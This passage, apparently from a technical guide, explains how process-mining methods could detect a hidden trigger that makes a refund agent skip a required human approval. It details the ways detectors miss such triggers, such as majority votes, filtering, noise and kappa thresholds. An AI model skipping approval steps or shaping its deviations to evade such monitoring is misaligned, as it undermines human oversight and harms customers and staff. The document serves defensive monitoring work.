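0.135 − (0.1 × 0.466 + 0.9 × 0.081) ≈ 0.016

| Test | Skips where it holds | Skips elsewhere | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller R | 99 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 0.016 |
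| Received after 18:00 | 99 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 0.016 |
| Both | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 0.051 |

An ordinary tree can't test both conditions at once, so it starts with one of them, say the reseller. Among R's 1,000 cases, testing the hour then has a gain of 0.346, because it separates 90 skips in 100 cases from 9 in 900. The result is:

```
Reseller R?
  no  → approval obtained            (9,000 cases, 90 skips)
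  yes → Received after 18:00?
          no  → approval obtained    (900 cases, 9 skips)
          yes → approval skipped     (100 cases, 90 skips)
```

The path to the last leaf is the hidden rule. Of the 100 cases that meet its condition, 90 are skips, so the rule's precision is 0.90. It covers 90 of the 189 skips, so its recall is about 0.48. The recall can't be much higher because the other 99 skips happened by chance.

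The tree can find this rule only if the hour of the day is a separate attribute. If the log contains only the full date and time, each test separates earlier requests from later ones, so describing every evening of the year would take hundreds of tests.

Some rules that a tree finds will be harmless, like the €20 threshold in the earlier example of a vague policy. If the policy's owners approve such a rule, it can serve as a standard for later cases. In a case study at the Dutch national railway company, Hoornstra, Mens and colleagues identified a related form of conformance checking, which tests whether the process followed the decisions taken.

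### Conditions that compare attributes

An ordinary decision tree compares each attribute with a fixed value. Suppose the agent skips approval whenever the refund exceeds the order price. No fixed refund threshold can express this rule, because a €140 refund exceeds the price of a €100 order but not that of a €200 order. The tree can only approximate the rule with many tests on refund and price.

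*Discovering Branching Conditions from Business Process Execution Logs* (De Leoni, Dumas and García-Bañuelos, 2013) extended decision mining to comparisons between variables, such as "refund > price". Its tool, BranchMiner, uses Daikon, a program designed to find conditions that always hold at a given point in other software. For each branch, Daikon lists the conditions that held in every case that took it. Many of these are irrelevant because they also hold on the other branch, as "refund > 0" does for every refund. BranchMiner therefore starts with the condition that has the highest information gain and adds another only if it increases the gain.

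A more elaborate version first uses a decision tree to divide the cases into groups, so that it can also find rules with "or". Both versions can create new attributes by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing existing ones. They can then find a rule such as "the applicant's salary is at least twice the instalment", but the number of combinations grows quickly.

De Leoni and colleagues tested the tool on 14 simulated decisions with 200 traces each. On the 11 rules without arithmetic, the version with grouping recovered every rule. The simpler version failed on the most complicated one, which combined "or" with "and", and returned a slightly different threshold on another. On the three rules with arithmetic, both versions found the original rule, an equivalent one or a close one. The simpler version took about 2 seconds on average, and the version with grouping took about 11.

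These tests were easier than the refund log. The simulated condition always determined the branch, whereas the refund rule has exceptions in both directions. De Leoni and colleagues also adjusted the data for rules that require two numbers to be equal, so that the condition held half the time, while the refund condition holds in 1% of cases.

### Triggers whose parts have no effect alone

Because tree learning adds one test at a time, it can miss a strong rule if no part of the rule has an effect alone. Suppose that half of all orders are in euros and half in pounds, and that half of the customers in each group ask for the refund in the other currency. The agent skips approval in 90% of cases if the two currencies differ and in 1% if they match. The skip rate is then 45.5% for each order currency and for each refund currency. Each attribute alone has an information gain of 0, although together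 they have a gain of 0.72.

In a real log, chance differences would make the two gains slightly larger than 0. If the algorithm happened to test one of the currencies first, it would find the rest of the rule at the next test. But with twenty attributes, most of them irrelevant, it could just as easily start with another attribute, or stop because no test has a large enough gain.

BranchMiner would do better here because it can test whether two attributes are equal. But it also builds its rules one condition at a time, so it would probably miss a trigger that shows up only when three attributes are combined. The analyst could add a column for every pair or triple of conditions, but with so many columns, some will seem to predict skips by chance.

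The actual refund rule is easier for the tree to learn because each part raises the skip rate on its own, which is enough for a first split.

### How a majority vote hides a trigger

Now suppose the log doesn't record the hour. The best available test is whether the seller is reseller R, whose group has 99 skips and 901 approvals. A leaf predicts the most common outcome among its cases, so the leaf for R and the leaf for all other sellers both predict "approval obtained". Because the split doesn't change any prediction, the algorithm normally removes it when it simplifies the tree. This leaves a single leaf that predicts approval, and no rule, even though the agent skips approval in 9.9% of cases for R and 1% for everyone else.

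The same thing can happen when every attribute is in the log. If the agent skipped approval in 40% of the cases that meet both conditions, the rate would be 40 times the ordinary one, but the leaf would still predict approval. To produce a guard, a trigger has to cause the deviation in more than half of the cases that reach the leaf. The leaf also has to be large enough, because analysts often set a minimum number of cases per leaf to avoid rules based on a few coincidences. Any minimum above 100 would rule out the leaf for R's evening requests.

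One remedy is to give skips more weight. If each skip counts ten times, R's group has a weight of 990 for skipping and 901 for approval, so its leaf predicts a skip. For the other sellers, the weights are 900 and 8,910, so the prediction is still "approval obtained". The new rule, "skip if the reseller is R", is a useful lead, but only 9.9% of the cases it flags are skips. Comparing the skip rates directly would reveal the same difference without a weight.

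The problem also occurs in real logs. In *Decision Mining Revisited* (2016), Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues studied a hospital's records of 1,056 patients with suspected sepsis. After blood tests, patients went to normal care, to intensive care or home. The ordinary tree produced the guard "false" for intensive care, meaning no patient could go there, because the patients who did were a minority in every leaf.

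### Overlapping rules

Mannhardt and colleagues' solution is to allow more than one branch under the same condition. Their method trains an ordinary tree, collects the cases that each leaf gets wrong, and trains a second tree on those. It then adds the resulting conditions to the guards with "or". For the hospital, this gave:

| Method | Normal care | Intensive care | Not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
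| Ordinary tree | Lactate measured | Never | Lactate not measured |
| Overlapping rules | Lactate measured | Lactate measured and low blood pressure | Lactate not measured, or measured without low blood pressure |

A patient with a lactate measurement and low blood pressure can now go to either kind of ward. Mannhardt and colleagues suggest that the final decision depends on circumstances missing from the log. The same could be true of an agent whose trigger is only partly recorded.

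They tested the method on 15 decision points from the hospital log and a log of more than 150,000 traffic fines in Italy. They measured fitness as the share of choices that satisfied the guard of the chosen branch, and precision by how few branches the guards permitted beyond those that cases took. Overlapping rules generally had higher fitness than ordinary trees but somewhat lower precision. At one hospital decision with six branches, the new method's precision was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for a method that always permitted any branch the tree had no rule for. At another, cases violated the ordinary guards about a third of the time, and the new method permitted all three branches under any condition.

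The method needs at least three branches to work properly. At a decision with two branches, all the cases that a leaf gets wrong took the other branch, so the second tree has no different outcomes to separate. The method then uses a majority vote instead and may add the leaf's whole condition to the other branch's guard.

The refund decision has only two branches. If the hour is missing from the log and the first tree is a single leaf, the guard for skipping becomes "true", so the agent may skip approval at any time. The result can be even more confusing when the log has both attributes. The ordinary tree finds the right rule, which is that the agent may skip approval for reseller R after 18:00. But the leaf for other sellers contains 90 unexpected skips that happened by chance, and if the extension accepts groups of more than 50, it adds "the reseller is not R" to the guard. The guard then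 also allows the agent to skip approval for any other seller at any hour.

### Accurate rules that explain nothing

The tree for the refund log is correct for 98.9% of cases, but a tree that always predicts approval is correct for 98.1%. Accuracy is a poor way to judge a rule about a rare deviation, and it can also mislead when both branches are common.

Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2021), in *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results*, compared an ordinary tree, BranchMiner and their own extended tree, which can compare two attributes. They used simulated quality checks on 2,000 workpieces, a log of loan applications and a log of travel expenses. Besides accuracy, they measured recall, the share of the true conditions that the method found, and precision, the share of the conditions it found that were true:

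| Log | Method | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workpieces | Ordinary tree | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| | BranchMiner | 98.7% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| | Extended tree | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Loans | Ordinary tree | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| | BranchMiner | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| | Extended tree | 73% | 1 | 0.14 |
| Travel expenses | Ordinary tree | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| | BranchMiner | 84.5% | 0 | 0 |
| | Extended tree | 83% | 1 | 1 |

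The true rule is that each of a workpiece's three measurements must be within its recorded tolerance. The ordinary tree instead learned fixed limits, such as "above 9.5 and at most 20.5" for a tolerance of 10 to 20. These limits worked because every workpiece in the data had the same tolerances, but they would fail if the tolerances changed.

Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma didn't know the true rules for the two real logs, so they assumed plausible ones, each with a single condition. The recall of 1 on the loan log therefore means only that the extended tree found the condition they expected, among others that looked meaningless. The comparison used three logs and only numerical attributes, so it can't establish which method is best in general, but it does show that a perfectly accurate rule can be wrong as an explanation. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma recommend treating mined rules as candidates and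 having someone who knows the process review them.

The travel log contains an example of an attribute that reveals the outcome. The task was to explain why some trips went over budget, and the ordinary tree's rule was that the overspent amount exceeded 10.11. This rule was correct in every test case because the overspent amount also records whether the trip went over budget.

Attributes recorded after a choice often have this effect. Suppose the refund log includes the name of the employee who approved each refund. The field is empty for all 189 skips and filled in for all other cases, so its information gain is 0.135, the entire entropy of the log, while the gain for reseller R is only 0.016. The tree would split on the employee's name first, predict every case correctly and stop without using the reseller.

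Rozinat and van der Aalst avoid this by using only attributes recorded before the decision point. But according to RWTH Aachen's manual for the *Decision Miner* in ProM, users can extend the scope to all attributes of the case. Rozinat and van der Aalst also mention adding waiting times and total durations from other ProM tools. For the refund log, it would be safe to include the time between the request and the end of the policy check, but not the total duration.

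### When the rule changes

All the methods above learn one rule from a finished log. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) instead presents a method that learns rules while the process is running and looks for decision drift, a change in a decision point, its branches or the rule for choosing between them. For an agent, drift could follow a new model version, a reworded instruction or a note in its memory.

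The software builds a process model from incoming events, finds the decision points and trains a tree for each, by default after 200 cases. It then tracks how often each tree is right, how often cases take each branch, and the average value of each attribute. A method called ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and tests whether the older and newer parts differ significantly. If they do, ADWIN shortens the window, and the software trains a new tree on recent cases only.

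In four simulated loan processes with 5,000 cases each, a change took place at case 2,500:

| Change | Case at which the software learned a new rule | Delay in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a full check falls from 80,000 to 50,000 | 3,005 | 505 |
| The rule also depends on income | 2,973 | 473 |
| A third kind of check becomes available | 2,562 | 62 |
| A new decision point appears | 2,622 | 122 |

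The average accuracy was between 0.96 and 0.99. The shortest delay slightly overstates how quickly the software learned an accurate rule, because the first new rule for the third kind of check was inaccurate and the software had to learn another at case 3,585. On a real loan log, the software learned new rules 19 times. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma think that this log probably contained no drift and that the software had too little data to learn a stable rule. If so, an analyst who treated each new rule as a change in the process would have had 19 false alarms.

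A rare trigger would probably take much longer to detect than the changes in the simulations. If the refund agent suddenly acquired the rule about reseller R, only about five of the next 505 cases would meet both conditions. They would add four or five skips to the five expected by chance, which would hardly change the average. To save memory, the software also keeps discarding rare pairs of consecutive activities, so it might drop the direct step from policy check to payment before learning when the agent takes that step.

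### Conditions outside the case

A trigger may also depend on an event in another case. For example, the agent might skip approval if staff approved a different refund for the same customer within the past hour. If each refund is a case, the earlier approval is in a different trace, and the table has no column for it. The analyst could add a column for "minutes since this customer's last approval", but would first have to suspect that it matters.

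Object-centric logs keep these links. *Extracting Process-Aware Decision Models from Object-Centric Process Data* (2024) notes that earlier decision mining algorithms were developed for XES logs and can't use this format directly. Merging several single-case logs afterwards can't recover how their objects were connected. The paper therefore calls for decision mining algorithms designed for object-centric logs. For the refund agent, the analyst would need to keep the customer and the approval as linked objects when first converting the telemetry, even if the initial analysis treats every refund separately.

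## Keeping rare paths that follow a rule

Analysts often filter out a rare branch before decision mining can find the rule behind it. *Turning Logs into Lumber* (2023) reviews 86 process mining papers, of which 55 filter the log first, and 13 of those 55 drop infrequent sequences. In the refund log, dropping infrequent sequences would delete the 189 cases without approval, which are the only evidence of the rule about reseller R.

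In *Data-driven Process Discovery*, Mannhardt and colleagues present the Data-aware Heuristic Miner, which extends the heuristics miner by learning a path and its condition together. It keeps a rare path in the model if the attributes are good predictors of when the path occurs, and otherwise treats the path as noise.

### Dependency under a condition

The paper's example is an emergency ward where the doctor normally visits a patient before the X-ray. One nurse, Alice, reverses the order to speed things up. Suppose the log has 100 cases with the nurse Joe and 50 with Alice. "X-ray" then comes directly before "visit" 50 times and directly after it 100 times. The ordinary dependency measure, which compares these two counts, gives

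(50 − 100) / (50 + 100 + 1) ≈ −0.33

so the heuristics miner treats the two steps as parallel. If one counts only Alice's cases, the result is

(50 − 0) / (50 + 0 + 1) ≈ 0.98

which indicates a strong dependency of the visit on the X-ray.

The general version needs three definitions. A *dependency condition* C for activities a and b is a classifier. It takes the latest attribute values recorded before an event and predicts 1 if b will directly follow a, or 0 if some other activity will. The *conditional directly-follows count* |a >C b| is the number of times that b directly follows a and the classifier predicts 1. The *conditional dependency measure* is then

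dependency_C(a, b) = (|a >C b| − |b >C a|) / (|a >C b| + |b >C a| + 1)

Both counts have to use the same condition. If the count of visits before X-rays used its own condition, "the nurse is not Alice", it would be 100, and the result would be −0.33 again.

The classifier is a C4.5 decision tree. To train the tree for "check policy" and "pay refund", the miner takes every event directly after a policy check and labels it 1 for a payment and 0 for an approval. It leaves out activities that come next only because they run in parallel, like the routine checks nurses make throughout a patient's stay. The tree uses only values recorded before the choice, so the approving employee's name can't reveal the outcome unless the analyst has copied it to every row of the case.

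### How the miner builds the map

The miner works in six steps:

1. Add an artificial start event and end event to every case.
2. Draw an arrow from a to b if their ordinary dependency reaches the *dependency threshold* and their directly-follows count, divided by the number of cases, reaches the *observation threshold*.
3. Train a decision tree for every ordered pair of activities.
4. Add an arrow for every pair whose tree reaches the *condition threshold* for quality and whose conditional dependency reaches the dependency threshold. This step has no minimum frequency.
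5. If an activity has no predecessor or no successor, connect it to its strongest neighbour. The analyst chooses whether to do this for every activity in the log or only for those already on the map.
6. Work out which successors of an activity are alternatives and which occur together. Keep a combination if its frequency, relative to the most common one, reaches the *binding threshold*.

In their simulation, Mannhardt and colleagues set the observation threshold to 0.06, the dependency threshold to 0.9, the binding threshold to 0.1 and the condition threshold to 0.5. With these values, step 2 leaves out the bypass in the refund log, because only 1.89% of cases use it. Its dependency is above 0.9 even under the condition "reseller R, after 18:00", where it is 90/91, or 0.99. Step 4 therefore restores the bypass only if the quality of the decision tree is high enough.

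Step 6 can still block the rare path. The policy check leads straight to the payment 189 times and to the approval 9,811 times, a ratio of 0.019. If the software applies the published formula literally, a binding threshold of 0.1 keeps the arrow from the check to the payment on the map but removes the option of following it. The analyst would have to lower this threshold to 0.019 or less.

### Cohen's kappa and the refund rule

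To judge a tree, Mannhardt and colleagues use Cohen's kappa instead of accuracy, because kappa favours good predictions of the rarer outcome. They note that other measures could take its place. Kappa compares the observed agreement between predictions and outcomes with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A perfect prediction gives 1, and a prediction no better than chance gives 0. For the refund rule, the counts are:

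| | Approval skipped | Approval obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts a skip | 90 | 10 |
| Rule predicts approval | 99 | 9,801 |

The rule is right in 9,891 of 10,000 cases, so the observed agreement is 0.9891. It predicts a skip in 1% of cases, and a skip occurs in 1.89%. If predictions and outcomes were unrelated, they would agree in 0.01 × 0.0189 + 0.99 × 0.9811 = 0.9715 of cases. Kappa is therefore 0.0176/0.0285, or about 0.62.

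The bypass survives if the condition threshold is at or below 0.62. At 0.6, whether it survives depends on chance, because ten more chance skips would lower kappa to just under 0.60. *Heuristic mining revamped* (2017) presents an interactive version of the miner that lets an analyst change the settings and immediately check how well the new model fits the log.

Kappa is 0.62 rather than 1 mostly because of the 99 chance skips. Without them, it would be 0.95. If the agent skipped approval in 3% of ordinary cases instead of 1%, kappa would be 0.36 and a threshold of 0.5 would remove the bypass, even though the agent would still skip approval in 90% of the cases that match the rule and only 3% of the others. The miner is therefore more likely to miss a trigger in an agent that often skips steps by chance.

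If the log doesn't record the hour, the tree never predicts a skip, because each leaf predicts by majority vote. Kappa and the conditional dependency are then both 0, so any condition threshold above 0 removes the bypass. Giving skips enough weight that the tree predicts one for all of reseller R's cases would raise kappa only to 0.14.

### A simulated hospital with rising noise

Mannhardt and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases of the emergency ward process, with about 900,000 events and three rare behaviours. Patients with the lowest priority, white, left straight after registration (1.4% of cases). Alice's patients had their X-ray first (19.1%). Patients with the dismissal type "out" needed an ambulance (4.3%). They then inserted one extra event at random into each of a growing share of the cases, from 0% to 40%, and counted how many changes were needed to turn the discovered map into the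 true one.

The data-aware miner found all three behaviours and the right condition for each in about three seconds. It handled noise well until a quarter of the cases contained an extra event. The ordinary heuristics miner with the same frequency filter was hardly affected by noise, but its map was wrong even without noise. Without the filter, it soon added arrows caused only by noise. The researchers left the inductive miner out of this comparison because its models have a different structure, but its model was already unsatisfactory with noise in 5% of cases.

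This test was easier than the refund log because each rule used a single attribute and the noise consisted of extra events, which rarely match one of the rare paths. In the refund log, a chance skip produces the same sequence as a triggered one.

### Traffic fines and hospital bills

The two real logs were the Italian traffic fines, with about 150,000 cases, and a hospital's billing records, with 100,000 cases. The condition threshold was 0.5 for the fines and 0.6 for the bills. The data-aware miner added nine arrows that the ordinary heuristics miner had left out:

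| Log | Step | Times | Kappa | Attributes in the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Appeal to judge → add penalty | 279 | 0.86 | amount, dismissal code, points, article of law |
| | Payment → add penalty | 3,629 | 0.89 | amount, whether paid |
| | Notify result of appeal → end | 83 | 0.56 | dismissal code, postal expenses |
| Bills | Fin → end | 3,619 | 0.98 | closing code |
| | Release → no code obtained | 1,674 | 0.62 | case type |
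| | Release → billed | 468 | 0.93 | case type |
| | No code obtained → billed | 1,481 | 0.84 | case type, specialty |
| | Reopen → delete | 1,128 | 0.83 | whether closed |
| | Reopen → change diagnosis | 212 | 0.97 | whether closed |

The resulting models could reproduce about 97% of the behaviour in each log. The inductive miner's model of the bills contained none of the six arrows, and its model of the fines didn't directly show the other three.

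A hospital billing employee reviewed the six conditions with the researchers and confirmed them. For example, two of the case types turned out to be exceptional, one for intensive care and the other for cases in which no billing code can be obtained. The researchers had no such expert for the fines and relied on an earlier study of the process.

The 83 fines that ended after an appeal include the closest match to a condition-triggered deviation. Most of the rule is harmless, because a fine should end there if the prefecture has dismissed it. But some fines with high postal expenses ended there without a dismissal, although the offenders still had to pay. Mannhardt and colleagues don't report how many such fines there were or why they ended. The threshold they used for the hospital would have removed the whole arrow, because its kappa was 0.56.

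Nobody knows the true rules behind either log, so these tests can't show how many rare paths the miner missed. Mannhardt and colleagues also caution that two logs support only limited claims about how well the method works in general.

### Laboratory tests in intensive care

In an independent application, Chen, Lu and colleagues looked for test results that lead doctors to order a further test (*Process Mining to Discover and Preserve Infrequent Relations in Event Logs*, 2021). They used records of critical-care patients with five diseases. For each disease, they ran the miner on patients of one sex and tested the rules on patients of the other.

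The miner found 24 rare steps, most of which occurred fewer than ten times. Chen and colleagues discarded 12 of them. Five had conditions with an accuracy below 70% in the other group, four involved the artificial start or end event, and three had conditions that didn't depend entirely on the preceding tests. The remaining conditions had an average accuracy of 87%. Under one of them, a sodium level of 129 or less led to another sodium test, which makes medical sense.

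Accuracy is weak evidence for such rare steps, and kappa in the second group would have been more informative. The five failures may not all be false discoveries, since Chen and colleagues point out that doctors may order tests differently for men and women.

### Rare patterns without conditions

A rare combination can consist entirely of common steps. *Discovering Infrequent Behavioral Patterns in Process Models* (Chapela-Campa, Mucientes and Lama) gives the example of a course taken by 100 students, where 44 skipped an optional class and 40 passed the exam at the first attempt, but only five did both. A process map with a frequency on each arrow doesn't show how few students did both.

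The WoMine-i algorithm takes a log and an existing process model and looks for parts of the model that few cases follow. It starts with a small pattern around each activity and gradually enlarges it, replaying the log each time to count the cases that follow the whole pattern. Once a pattern falls below the chosen frequency, the algorithm normally stops enlarging it, because adding more required steps can't make it more common. Patterns can include choices, parallel steps and loops. An older method that ignored extra events between the steps of a pattern gave a figure of 40% for the five students.

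Chapela-Campa and colleagues tested WoMine-i on four real logs, looking for patterns in fewer than 5% of cases. In a Dutch bank's log of loan offers, it found that 2% of cases went back to selecting an offer after a cancellation, when they should probably have ended. The results depend heavily on which discovery algorithm produced the process model. For the same log, WoMine-i found 21 rare patterns in one algorithm's model and 4 in another's.

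WoMine-i searches only paths that the model contains, so it would report the bypass (with a frequency of 1.89%) if given the unfiltered model of the refund process, but nothing if given the filtered one. It also ignores attributes, so it would put the 90 triggered skips and the 99 chance skips in the same pattern. It is more useful for finding a rare path that the analyst can then investigate by decision mining, especially if the path is several steps long.

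### Choosing rules by compression

Wiegand, Klakow and Vreeken (2022), in *Discovering Interpretable Data-to-Sequence Generators*, also learn a graph of events together with rules on attributes that determine which path a case takes. Their algorithm, ConSequence, selects the model that compresses the data best and has no separate quality threshold like kappa. A rule is worth including if it shortens the description of the log by more than the length of the rule itself. They report that the method is particularly robust against noise.

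A rough calculation suggests that this criterion would suit the refund log. Testing both conditions has an information gain of about 0.05 bits per case, which saves about 500 bits over 10,000 cases. Specifying one pair of conditions out of 19,000 takes about 14 bits. Even if 3% of ordinary cases had skips by chance, the saving would be about 390 bits, whereas kappa would fall to 0.36. The actual figures would differ because ConSequence uses its own encoding. It would also still have to find the rule among all the candidates.

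Some recent methods learn rules, but not from attributes. In *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery*, Norouzifar and van der Aalst start with traces already labelled desirable or undesirable, learn which orders of steps distinguish the two groups, and build a separate model for each. If the label for the refund log were "approval missing", the best rule would be that no approval occurs, which only repeats the label.

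### Triggers that the data-aware miner would miss

None of these tests involved AI agents, whose logs are likely to contain several kinds of trigger that the data-aware miner handles badly. The miner looks only at pairs of consecutive activities, and Mannhardt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't discover longer sequences that depend on a condition. Suppose that before paying without approval, the refund agent sometimes writes a note, sometimes repeats the order lookup and sometimes does neither. The 90 triggered skips are then spread over several pairs, so the miner has fewer cases from which to learn the rule for each pair.

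The condition can depend on a value from much earlier in the case, but only if no later event has overwritten it. For example, a tool error during the order lookup might make the agent skip approval. But if every tool call records its result in the same "status" attribute, the successful policy check just before the choice replaces "error" with "ok". Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each laboratory test its own column. Similarly, an agent's log could have one status column per tool.

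Other methods can connect distant steps but have other limitations. *SEQRET*, by Siji, Cüppers and colleagues, mines rules in which one sequence of events leads to another. Such rules could suit a trigger such as a tool error, but the reseller is an attribute, not an event. The method in *Discovering Process Models With Long-Term Dependencies While Providing Guarantees* (2022) ignores infrequent deviations by design.

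Triggers in free text are harder to find. A decision tree can split cases by amount or reseller, but if every customer writes a different message, the message column has 10,000 values that each occur once. To find a trigger such as the word "urgent", the analyst would first have to add a column that records whether the word appears, and so would need some idea of which words might matter.

An agent with 60 activities has 3,600 ordered pairs, so some rare step will probably fit a condition by coincidence. Mannhardt and colleagues calculate kappa on cases held back from training, which guards against a tree that fits only its training data. This gives less protection if the analyst then picks the best of thousands of trees. Computing time is unlikely to be the main problem, since the miner took only a few seconds on the hospital bills, which have 21 activities.

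A rare trigger can also be missed among chance deviations. Suppose only ten refund cases meet both conditions and the agent skips approval in nine of them, while the other 9,990 cases contain 100 chance skips. Kappa is then only 0.15, because chance skips outnumber the triggered ones by about eleven to one. The conditional dependency is 9/10, exactly the usual threshold, so with one fewer triggered skip the rule would fail that test as well. The small count alone wouldn't rule out a discovery, since the miner kept a step that occurred only 83 times among 150,000 fines.

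## Comparing deviating cases with conforming ones

An analyst can label each case as deviating or conforming, usually from its alignment, and then look for attributes or patterns of events that are more common in one group than in the other. This comparison doesn't require a choice point in a process model, as decision mining does, or a pair of consecutive steps, as the data-aware miner does.

This comparison can find a trigger that a decision tree misses. If the refund log doesn't record the hour, the tree's majority vote hides the trigger, but the skip rate is still 9.9% for reseller R (99 of 1,000 cases) and 1.0% for everyone else. If the seller made no difference, R's 1,000 cases would contain about 19 skips, give or take four. With twenty attributes of ten values each, the analyst makes 200 such comparisons and has to correct for their number, but even after that correction 99 skips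 are far too many for chance. The comparison finds only half of the rule, but it narrows the search to R's 99 skips, for which the analyst can look up facts that the log lacks, such as when each customer's email arrived.

Some methods for agents learn only from successful runs and flag whatever looks different. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that these reference runs can become outdated as the agent and its tasks change. Comparing deviating and conforming cases from the same period reduces this problem. It also rules out unusual features that are equally common in both groups.

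### Average fitness instead of a majority vote

In *Attribute-Based Conformance Diagnosis*, Grohs and Rehse (2023) automate the comparison with a regression tree. They compute each case's fitness and add it to the log, along with the case's duration. They then turn each categorical attribute into yes/no columns, one per value, and fit a tree that splits the log wherever a split best predicts fitness. Each leaf predicts the average fitness of its cases, so even a small share of deviations changes the prediction.

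In the refund log, a conforming case has a fitness of 1 and a case without approval has about 0.91. Average fitness is 0.991 for reseller R and 0.999 for everyone else, so the tree can split on the reseller even if the log doesn't include the hour. This split explains about 4% of the variation in fitness. If the log includes the hour, a second split on the hour raises this to 42%.

Grohs and Rehse tested the method on seven logs of business travel and loan applications. Trees with three levels explained between 16% and 82% of the variation, and trees with seven levels explained between 22% and 84%. Only one log came with an official process model, and the trees explained the least variation in that log. For the other six, Grohs and Rehse discovered a model from the most common sequences, so fitness measured how closely a case resembled common behaviour. They do not report testing the trees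 on new cases.

For the refund log, the analyst should leave out the duration column, because a short duration is a result of skipping approval. Fitness mixes all types of deviation, as Grohs and Rehse acknowledge, so many harmless repeated lookups could obscure the missing approvals. Giving each type its own label avoids this. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* describes such labels, for example 1 if a case contains a particular activity and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary classifier can then learn to predict them.

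### Subgroup discovery

Subgroup discovery searches directly for conditions under which a label is unusually common. A tree has to divide all the cases among its leaves, but subgroup discovery can report conditions that overlap. A common way to score a condition C is weighted relative accuracy:

WRAcc(C) = P(C) × (P(D | C) − P(D))

Here D again stands for the deviation. The score is high if the condition covers many cases and their deviation rate is far above the average. Multiplying it by the number of cases gives the number of deviations beyond what the average rate would produce. Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Business Process Deviance Mining*, use the same quantity under the name Piatetsky-Shapiro to rate rules. For the refund log with the hour included, the scores are:

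| Condition | Cases | Skip rate | WRAcc | Extra skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller R and after 18:00 | 100 | 90% | 0.0088 | 88 |
| Reseller R | 1,000 | 9.9% | 0.0080 | 80 |
| After 18:00 | 1,000 | 9.9% | 0.0080 | 80 |

The full rule does only slightly better than the rule without the hour. Dropping the hour adds R's 900 earlier cases to the group. At the average rate of 1.89%, these cases would contain 17 skips, but they contain 9, so including them reduces the group's excess of skips over the average rate by only 8.

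A search may therefore stop at the shorter rule. Many algorithms start with single conditions, keep the best few and try adding a second condition to each. If the analyst requires each addition to improve the score by at least 0.001, the search stops at reseller R, because the hour adds only 0.0008. A minimum group size of 200 cases also stops it there. If the agent skipped approval in 2% of R's earlier cases instead of 1%, the shorter rule would have the higher score.

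One remedy is to give less weight to the size of the group. With the square root of P(C) in place of P(C), the full rule scores 0.088 and reseller R alone scores 0.025. The analyst can also check how much adding a second condition to each reported one changes the deviation rate. Here the rate rises from 9.9% to 90%.

Subgroup discovery can also find triggers whose parts have no effect alone, if it tests pairs directly. In the earlier example of an agent that skips approval when the order and the refund are in different currencies, each currency alone scores 0, but the pair "order in euros, refund in pounds" scores 0.11. A computer can easily test all 19,000 pairs in a log with twenty attributes of ten values each. Testing all 1.14 million triples is still feasible, but many more of them will fit the deviations by coincidence.

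### Patterns of events

Deviance mining applies the same comparison to sequences of events. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the field and tested seven ways of turning a sequence into attributes. The simplest counts how often each activity occurs in a case. The others use combinations: sets of activities that occur together, four kinds of repeated block, and iterative patterns, which allow other events between their steps. For each set of attributes, the researchers trained decision trees and two other kinds of classifier, then tested them on held-out cases.

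| Log | Cases | Deviating cases | Share deviating | Best result with combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens software | 4,280 | Run ended in an error | 50% | 88 to 90% accuracy |
| MySQL database | 102 | Run ended in an error | 50% | 100% accuracy |
| Insurance claims | 276 | Claim rejected | 71% | 85% accuracy, against 84% with counts |
| Insurance claims | 5,116 | Took over 30 days | 62% | Virtually no gain over counts |
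| Chest pain patients | 811 | Took over 180 minutes | 45% | Virtually no gain over counts |
| Mental health referrals | 28,776 | Took over 5 days | 44% | Virtually no gain over counts |

Combinations were most useful for the two software logs. In the Siemens log, a pattern of three commands predicted failure, although the tree formed no rule from the counts of those commands. The four logs of human work varied much more from case to case. Agents are software, but their runs can also vary a lot, so it isn't obvious which result applies to them.

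Rare deviations would be harder for this method. Deviating cases made up between 44% and 71% of these logs, compared with 1.89% of the refund log. Nguyen and colleagues also considered only patterns with a frequency of at least 25%. They duplicated deviating cases in three of the logs to balance them with the conforming ones, and without this step the refund bypass would be far too rare to reach that minimum.

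Some patterns only reflect the label. In the chest pain log, most rules involved the number of nursing notes, which naturally increases with the length of stay. To avoid this problem with the rejected insurance claims, Nguyen and colleagues removed two activities that record the decision to decline. Removing "get approval" from the refund log for the same reason makes all 10,000 sequences identical. The seven methods use only activity names, so they can't find a rule about the reseller. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the data attached to events probably contains important information about deviations.

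### Triggers in the history of a case

Some triggers lie in what happened earlier in the case. Suppose that a failed order lookup makes the agent skip approval later. In one such case, the agent reads the request, gets an error from the lookup, repeats it successfully, checks the policy and pays. The learning methods above need one row per case, so the analyst has to condense these events into columns:

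| Kind of column | Example | This case | A case without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value | Status of the last tool call | ok | ok |
| Count | Tool errors so far | 1 | 0 |
| Subsequence | Failed lookup, then policy check | yes | no |
| Temporal rule | A successful lookup follows every failed one | satisfied | satisfied |

The latest value doesn't show the error because later calls have overwritten it. The temporal rule doesn't show it either, since it holds both when the agent recovers from an error and when there is no error. Adding a column for whether the rule was activated would distinguish these cases. The count works here, but it would not be enough if the agent skipped approval only when the error came after the policy check. A subsequence or a rule about order could capture that condition. *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021)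 combines sequential patterns, such as subsequences, with declarative ones, which are rules like those in DECLARE.

As in decision mining, these columns should use only events before the choice, because a count over the whole case would include the approval itself.

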